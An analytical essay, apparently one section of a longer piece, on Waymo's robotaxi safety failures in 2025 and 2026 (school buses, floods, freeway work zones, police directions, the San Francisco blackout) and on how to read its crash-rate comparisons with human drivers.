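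There were 14 violations before Waymo's letter of 5 November and 10 in the ten weeks after it, which included school holidays. In November, the district had put the average at 1.5 a week. The numbers are small, and Waymo may have had more cars in Austin by January, but they aren't evidence that the correction solved most of the problem there.

Four hours with buses in a car park can provide many recordings of different buses with their lights flashing, but those recordings are less likely to include a long wait in traffic while another priority vehicle approaches from behind. If the software recognises the bus but gives priority to something else, more recordings of buses won't correct the error.

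Hafezizadeh had a different explanation, that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, where a driver stops and then goes. On a bus's camera, this would look the same as the fault Waymo described, because in both cases the car stops and then drives past. But correcting one fault would leave the other in place. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it corrected, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the difference is consistent with a second cause but doesn't prove there is one.

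### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

No correction to the car's priorities would have removed the cause of one of the later violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, published a preliminary account of that violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another driver went past. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind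 followed, and nobody was hurt.

This car detected that it needed help, but the software let one wrong answer from a remote assistant reverse the safe choice the car had already made. Koopman had worried about a different failure, in which a car might not detect that it needed help. A developer can test for the failure seen here by having the simulated assistant give a wrong answer in some runs, even if the scene is otherwise ordinary.

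In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new review of 2,895 cars to find out whether the 2025 correction had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

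Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the correction was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the correction and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come afterwards, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost three-quarters. It is encouraging that there have been no citations since March, but that period includes the summer, when few school buses run, and most districts may not have cameras like Austin's. The review doesn't mean that NHTSA has found the correction inadequate.

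### A flood that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but still drove in, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The floodwater washed it off the road, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

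The recall covers faster roads, where the cars might slow for such water but not stop. The car had noticed the hazard but chosen the wrong response. Waymo doesn't say why the speed of the road mattered. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it, so the software may have weighed the two dangers wrongly.

Two months earlier, Waymo had shown a flooded cul-de-sac among the scenes generated by its world model. It hasn't published how it used that scene, or whether the software on the road in April had been trained on any simulated flood. A flooded cul-de-sac also differs from a flooded fast road. The recall therefore isn't evidence for or against training on generated floods.

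Engineers could have exposed this fault in a simulator without realistic water. They could have given the planning software the message "possibly deep water ahead" at a range of speeds and distances, with and without a car behind, and checked whether it stopped. Such tests need few resources, but someone must first decide that stopping is the right response.

Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to use weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Avoidance works only for events that someone can at least roughly predict, such as floods after heavy rain. It also doesn't seem to have been enough at first. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, when its cars were entering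 flooded streets. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio.

### Freeway works and the California ban

Waymo began driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars entered construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, and mentioned "other events" without saying how many.

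Six of the 13 entries happened in Phoenix, where cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better list of planned closures can prevent entries like those in Phoenix, but it helps less when a car swerves into a closed lane to avoid another hazard.

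Elliot Slade was in a Waymo car that drove through roadworks that month. He told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

The 13 entries came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on 19 April and all seven in the Bay Area on a single day. Cars with identical software may all make the same mistake at a set of cones until somebody notices, whereas most human drivers get it right and the rest make different mistakes. The entries are therefore closer to three separate failures than to 13, and a calculation that assumes independent trials, such as the rule of three, would overstate how much information they provide.

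Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

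The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports from the recall documents that eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that Waymo had tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November, before the last three entries. The eight earlier cars had failed to recognise correctly that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles had closed a lane.

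In another incident that month, highway police were running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. The department told CBS News that these incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections in the spring. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the incidents on US Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended driverless freeway trips in other states as well. According to Rivers, it still had no permanent fix at the end of November.

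The recurrence shows that the June update didn't remove the fault. The update may still have helped, but Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars passed correctly before and after it. Waymo was also expanding its freeway service, which reached Austin in September.

Freeway roadworks should suit simulation well, because engineers know what a closure consists of and a program can rearrange the cones, signs, lorries and patrol cars in many combinations. To reveal the Bay Area fault, though, the simulated scene would also need a second hazard that pushes the car towards the cones. The car could pass separate tests of each hazard, since the fault may lie in how the software chooses between them.

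### An officer hidden by traffic

The second November recall concerns an officer directing traffic, a kind of event that Waymo had prepared for. The crash behind it happened on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on a car-news site, describes the sequence from Waymo's filing:

1. An officer at a junction signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it stopped.
2. Crossing traffic came between the car and the officer.
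3. The junction ahead looked clear, and the car moved off.
4. It hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The software had recognised the officer and interpreted the gesture correctly, but it did not retain the instruction while the officer was out of sight. Tiền Phong reports that this was the only collision Waymo linked to the fault. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November, six months after the crash.

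Like the officer in the rain cape, this is a new variation of a listed event, but it is a much more ordinary one, because vehicles pass between a waiting car and an officer at almost any busy junction. Engineers could have produced it in a simulator by adding one lorry to a scene they already had. It is not known whether Waymo had done so.

The car failed when no officer was in view, so collecting more pictures of officers would not have helped. Like OpenAI's robot hand and ANYmal, the car needed memory, but it had to retain an order that still applied after the person who gave it was out of sight. A network might learn this in simulation if the officer often disappeared behind traffic and the score penalised moving off too early, but would be less likely to if the officer always stayed in view.

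### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car may also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

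A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 4, so every car gets an answer almost immediately. If a blackout raises the number of requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by 5 cars each minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 10 minutes. Meanwhile, the stationary cars block junctions and create difficult situations for other cars, which may then request help too.

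Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the cars were blocking one another. Writing before Waymo had published its explanation, he considered whether the power cut had disrupted wireless communications, the cars had rejected the assistants' suggestions, or Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He thought a poor sorting system could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

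Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes.

Smith described the conditions as "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allowed for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation had also recommended planning for emergencies of this general kind.

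A simulation of one car at one dark junction would probably have missed the problem, because the simulated assistant would have had no other requests to answer. Engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet and the staff to find it. A program that generates requests and answers them at a fixed rate would show the queue growing, without realistic images or even streets.

A blackout, flood or earthquake affects hundreds of cars in the same hour, so requests for help surge instead of arriving at the fairly steady rate that randomly scattered events would produce. A fleet can therefore have enough assistants for an average week but far too few for one of these emergencies.

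Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts in the area, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively and with fewer requests for human checks. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also means the cars must handle more junctions safely without a human check.

### Were these edge cases?

In a July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison rejected the description of emergency scenes as "edge cases" and wrote of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal, reports that cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters and had failed to respond to smoke and fire. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when nothing has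 broken but the system as designed can't do what the situation requires. He asked developers to meet the agency by the end of the month with solutions. The letter named no companies or incidents.

Waymo has described similar events in different terms. The Straits Times reports that Waymo attributed its cars driving into closed lanes to "unusual circumstances". Waymo also told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps" as it expanded into more complex driving (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

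The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the incidents by miles driven or by how often road workers encounter them. If Waymo was still driving 4 million miles a week in the autumn, as it had in June, the 11 closed-lane entries between 1 October and 9 November happened about once every 2 million miles, or once in 200 years for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year. For road workers in California, a driverless car entered a closed lane somewhere in the fleet's territory roughly every four days. Morrison's argument is stronger as a claim about design, because anyone who builds a car for public roads knows that it will meet fire engines and cones.

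None of the reconstructed failures involved an unforeseen event in the strict sense. Waymo's software had a feature for school buses, a category for water too deep to cross, a rule for dark traffic lights and a way of reading officers' gestures. Freeway works were also a known hazard, although the cars didn't always recognise them. The failures came mostly from three sources:

- Priorities: the software put clearing the way for a bus above waiting for it, and avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the roadworks. The flood probably belongs here too.
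- Combinations: an officer and a passing vehicle, or a new prediction method and an old rule.
- Scale: a safety check that worked for a small fleet in a small outage failed for a large fleet in a large one.

The Phoenix ramp incidents fit none of these well. The cars failed to recognise the signs, and training on more examples might correct that.

In the August school-bus fault, the remote assistant's mistake and the hidden officer incident, the car correctly stopped at first. The mistake came seconds or minutes later, when something led the software to determine that it could go. Developers who score a simulated scene mainly by how the car reacts when a hazard appears would give all three a good mark.

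Developers could have thought of these events in advance, and could have staged most of them in a fairly basic simulator. This is encouraging for simulation as a method.

### Why strange events rarely appear in recall filings

Truly unforeseen events may matter even if they rarely lead to recalls. A company files a recall when it can describe a defect and offer a remedy, which is easiest when the same thing has gone wrong several times. Suppose a fleet made 100 serious mistakes in a year, of which 40 involved school buses and 60 were each unlike anything before. The school bus mistakes would lead to a recall and the other 60 might lead to none, although together they were the larger problem. Recalls therefore tend to support Koopman's first case, in which a few kinds of surprise keep repeating, whether or not that is true of real roads.

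The filings also leave out what Waymo had simulated beforehand. A crash after ten thousand simulated encounters with hidden officers would suggest that simulation is weak preparation, whereas a crash after none would show only that simulation should have been used. The published accounts are consistent with either possibility. Koopman has asked how faults like the one with school buses get through validation, and he hopes that the NTSB's final report, which he expected to take one to two years, will contain lessons for other companies.

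Reports of this quality come almost entirely from Waymo, which has by far the most prominent driverless service in the United States. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* notes that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, but describes no mechanism to compare with Waymo's. Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, according to Texas Public Radio. A short record of failures may reflect careful engineering, fewer miles driven, or fewer people watching.

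Incident reports also leave out successes. Waymo's count of 7,000 dark junctions is a rare exception, and the company published it in its own defence. The Austin district's average of 1.5 school bus violations a week would be a failure rate of one in 1,000 if Waymo's cars met 1,500 loading buses a week, or one in 100 if they met 150.

The same gap makes it hard to compare the cars with human drivers. People in Austin illegally pass school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, and people drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was still perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but he reports that Waymo considers its cars better than people at this. Deciding between these views would require knowing how many loading buses each group of drivers met, and Waymo's recall filing doesn't include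 that number.

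## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders know how much driving its crashes came from, which they don't know for the school bus failures. Its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports on its safety page that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The calculation needs only the number of crashes and miles for each group, but small differences in counting methods can change the result a great deal.

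### Which crashes count

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, including very minor ones. Until the rules changed in 2025, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers. Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes, and NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 60 per cent of those that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone.

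The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as about 57 reported crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Better driving may explain some of the drop, but the 2025 rule change also removed many trivial incidents from the count, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

Waymo's own comparison counts injuries and inflated airbags, which are harder to overlook. For injuries of any severity, it also raises the human rate by almost half to allow for the 32 per cent that police miss. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The 32 per cent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

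Crash rates also depend on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but its crash rate would look twice as high next to the figure of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo avoids this problem by counting crashed vehicles per mile for both driverless and human-driven cars.

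### Matching the roads and stating the uncertainty

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco by this measure and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet that moved from San Francisco to Phoenix would have fewer crashes without driving any better.

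Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for the time of day, even though crashes are more frequent late at night, because the traffic counts are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including them is appropriate for estimating how many injuries the fleet prevents, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cars drive as well as an attentive person.

Waymo gives confidence intervals with its rates, which matter most when there are few crashes. Its percentages imply that its cars had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. A fleet that averaged 8.8 such crashes over that distance would still have three or fewer about one time in 40, and a fleet that averaged 0.6 would have three or more equally rarely. If the human figure is exact, the data are consistent with a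 reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent.

Waymo's update at 170 million miles and its edition of March 2026 show how the headline figures have moved:

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury or fatal crashes | Fewer crashes with an airbag inflated in any vehicle | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
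| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

Each row includes the miles in the rows above it, and the changes between rows are too small to show that the cars improved. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that set off an airbag, the rates were 0.29 and 1.61.

### Which kinds of crash fell most

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Compared with the human benchmarks, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer of these collisions with injuries (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer in which an airbag inflated (76 to 98 per cent). Kusano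 oversees safety research at Waymo, so the study does not replace one by outside researchers, even though it was peer-reviewed.

The pattern was much the same by June 2026, in Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
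| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions fell least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The table doesn't distinguish crashes where the Waymo car was hit from those where it hit another vehicle. The Los Angeles Times found that 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County so far in 2026 happened while the Waymo car was stopped. These counts include crashes the car could do little to prevent, such as being hit by an inattentive driver while waiting at a red light, and crashes it made more likely by stopping where nobody expected it to.

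### What outside researchers found

IIHS examined 736 crashes that happened on public roads between 2021 and 2024 while the automation was driving. It judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

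That is a reduction of 68 per cent overall, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. Austin had few miles, so its result means little. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, but its figure is for injuries and runs to June 2026, while the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property and stops in 2024. For injury crashes in all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, close to Waymo's figure. Since IIHS chose its own cases, this is fairly strong evidence that the reduction in injuries is real.

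Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference.

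Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so similar crash rates don't exist for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports, but this doesn't show how often their vehicles crash.

### How a fleet can crash rarely and still mishandle unusual scenes

Waymo argues on its safety page that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations people meet, because otherwise its crash rates would be higher. This is persuasive for Waymo's own examples, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and a driver running a red light, because a large fleet meets them regularly, but much less so for the scenes in the recalls.

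One reason is that a car can avoid many crashes without understanding what is going on. It keeps to the speed limit, is never drunk or distracted, watches in every direction and brakes quickly for anything solid in its lane, familiar or not. These habits help in ordinary traffic and in many strange situations, but they don't help the car work out what an officer wants, or that a row of cones closes the lane it is about to enter.

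Many failures also harm people without a collision. A crash rate doesn't include the junctions that Waymo's cars blocked during the San Francisco blackout, for example. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which the Waymo car made contact with something, because police records leave out vehicles that didn't. If a Waymo car blocks a lane and two drivers collide while trying to get round it, that crash isn't counted. The comparison also excludes freeways, so the drives into closed freeway lanes would not have counted even if somebody had been hurt.

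The third reason is that consistent failure in a rare situation would barely change the headline figure. Suppose Waymo's fleet met a certain situation once every million miles and failed every time, injuring someone in one failure out of ten. Over 271.3 million miles, it would have failed in all of its roughly 271 attempts. Yet its injury rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82 to 80 per cent.

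To find such a failure, a regulator would need a rate per encounter, which is missing for school buses. Waymo could probably calculate such rates from its cars' recordings, at least for situations its software recognises.

### What low crash rates say about unforeseen events

The averages put an upper limit on the harm unforeseen events have caused so far. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Even if unforeseen events caused all 183, that is less than a fifth of the human total. The fleet therefore either handled most of the unforeseen events it met or failed in ways that seldom injured anyone in a crash involving its cars.

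The low crash rate is good news for passengers, and it is evidence against the idea that a system must have seen each kind of danger to handle it safely. But the rate reflects only events common enough to have come up, so it doesn't measure how the cars would respond to a kind of danger they have never encountered.

A low crash rate also doesn't show where the skill came from, because it reflects the whole service: training on recordings, practice in simulators, detailed maps, lidar, remote assistants, and decisions to keep cars away from roads that may flood. Waymo credits remote assistance with part of its ability to expand safely.

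Waymo could isolate the effect of simulation by giving half its fleet software that had never practised on generated rare scenes, then comparing the two halves. If their injury rates were 0.67 and 0.54 per million miles, a difference of 20 per cent, each half would need to drive about 530 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At 4 million miles a week for the whole fleet, that would take five years. It would also mean knowingly putting less-prepared cars on the road. Staging the same rare scenes for both versions on a test track would be faster and safer, but it could only test scenes that someone had thought of.

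### New places, deaths and many cars at once

The figures come from five metropolitan areas with little or no snow. Matthew Raifman, the Berkeley researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars are likely "quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only in the places where companies are allowed to operate them today. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. According to Jacobs, half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS studied were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

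Waymo has since opened to the public in Dallas, Houston and Nashville, which the comparison does not yet include. Its record elsewhere is a reason for optimism about all three, because intersections and pedestrians are much alike in most American cities. That record is weaker evidence of how its cars will handle icy roads in Denver, where Waymo is preparing to start service.

There have been too few deaths to compare death rates reliably. The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes within the 271.3 million miles: a collision of several vehicles in San Francisco and a crash in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in either. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over that distance. Two deaths are consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than a tenth of the national rate to more than double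 it. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately and includes them with serious injuries.

The usual confidence intervals also assume that crashes happen independently. For Waymo's 183 injury crashes, such an interval puts the reduction between about 79 and 85 per cent. If an earthquake or a faulty software update caused 100 more injury crashes in a single afternoon, the reduction would drop to 72 per cent, well outside the interval, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier crash counts.
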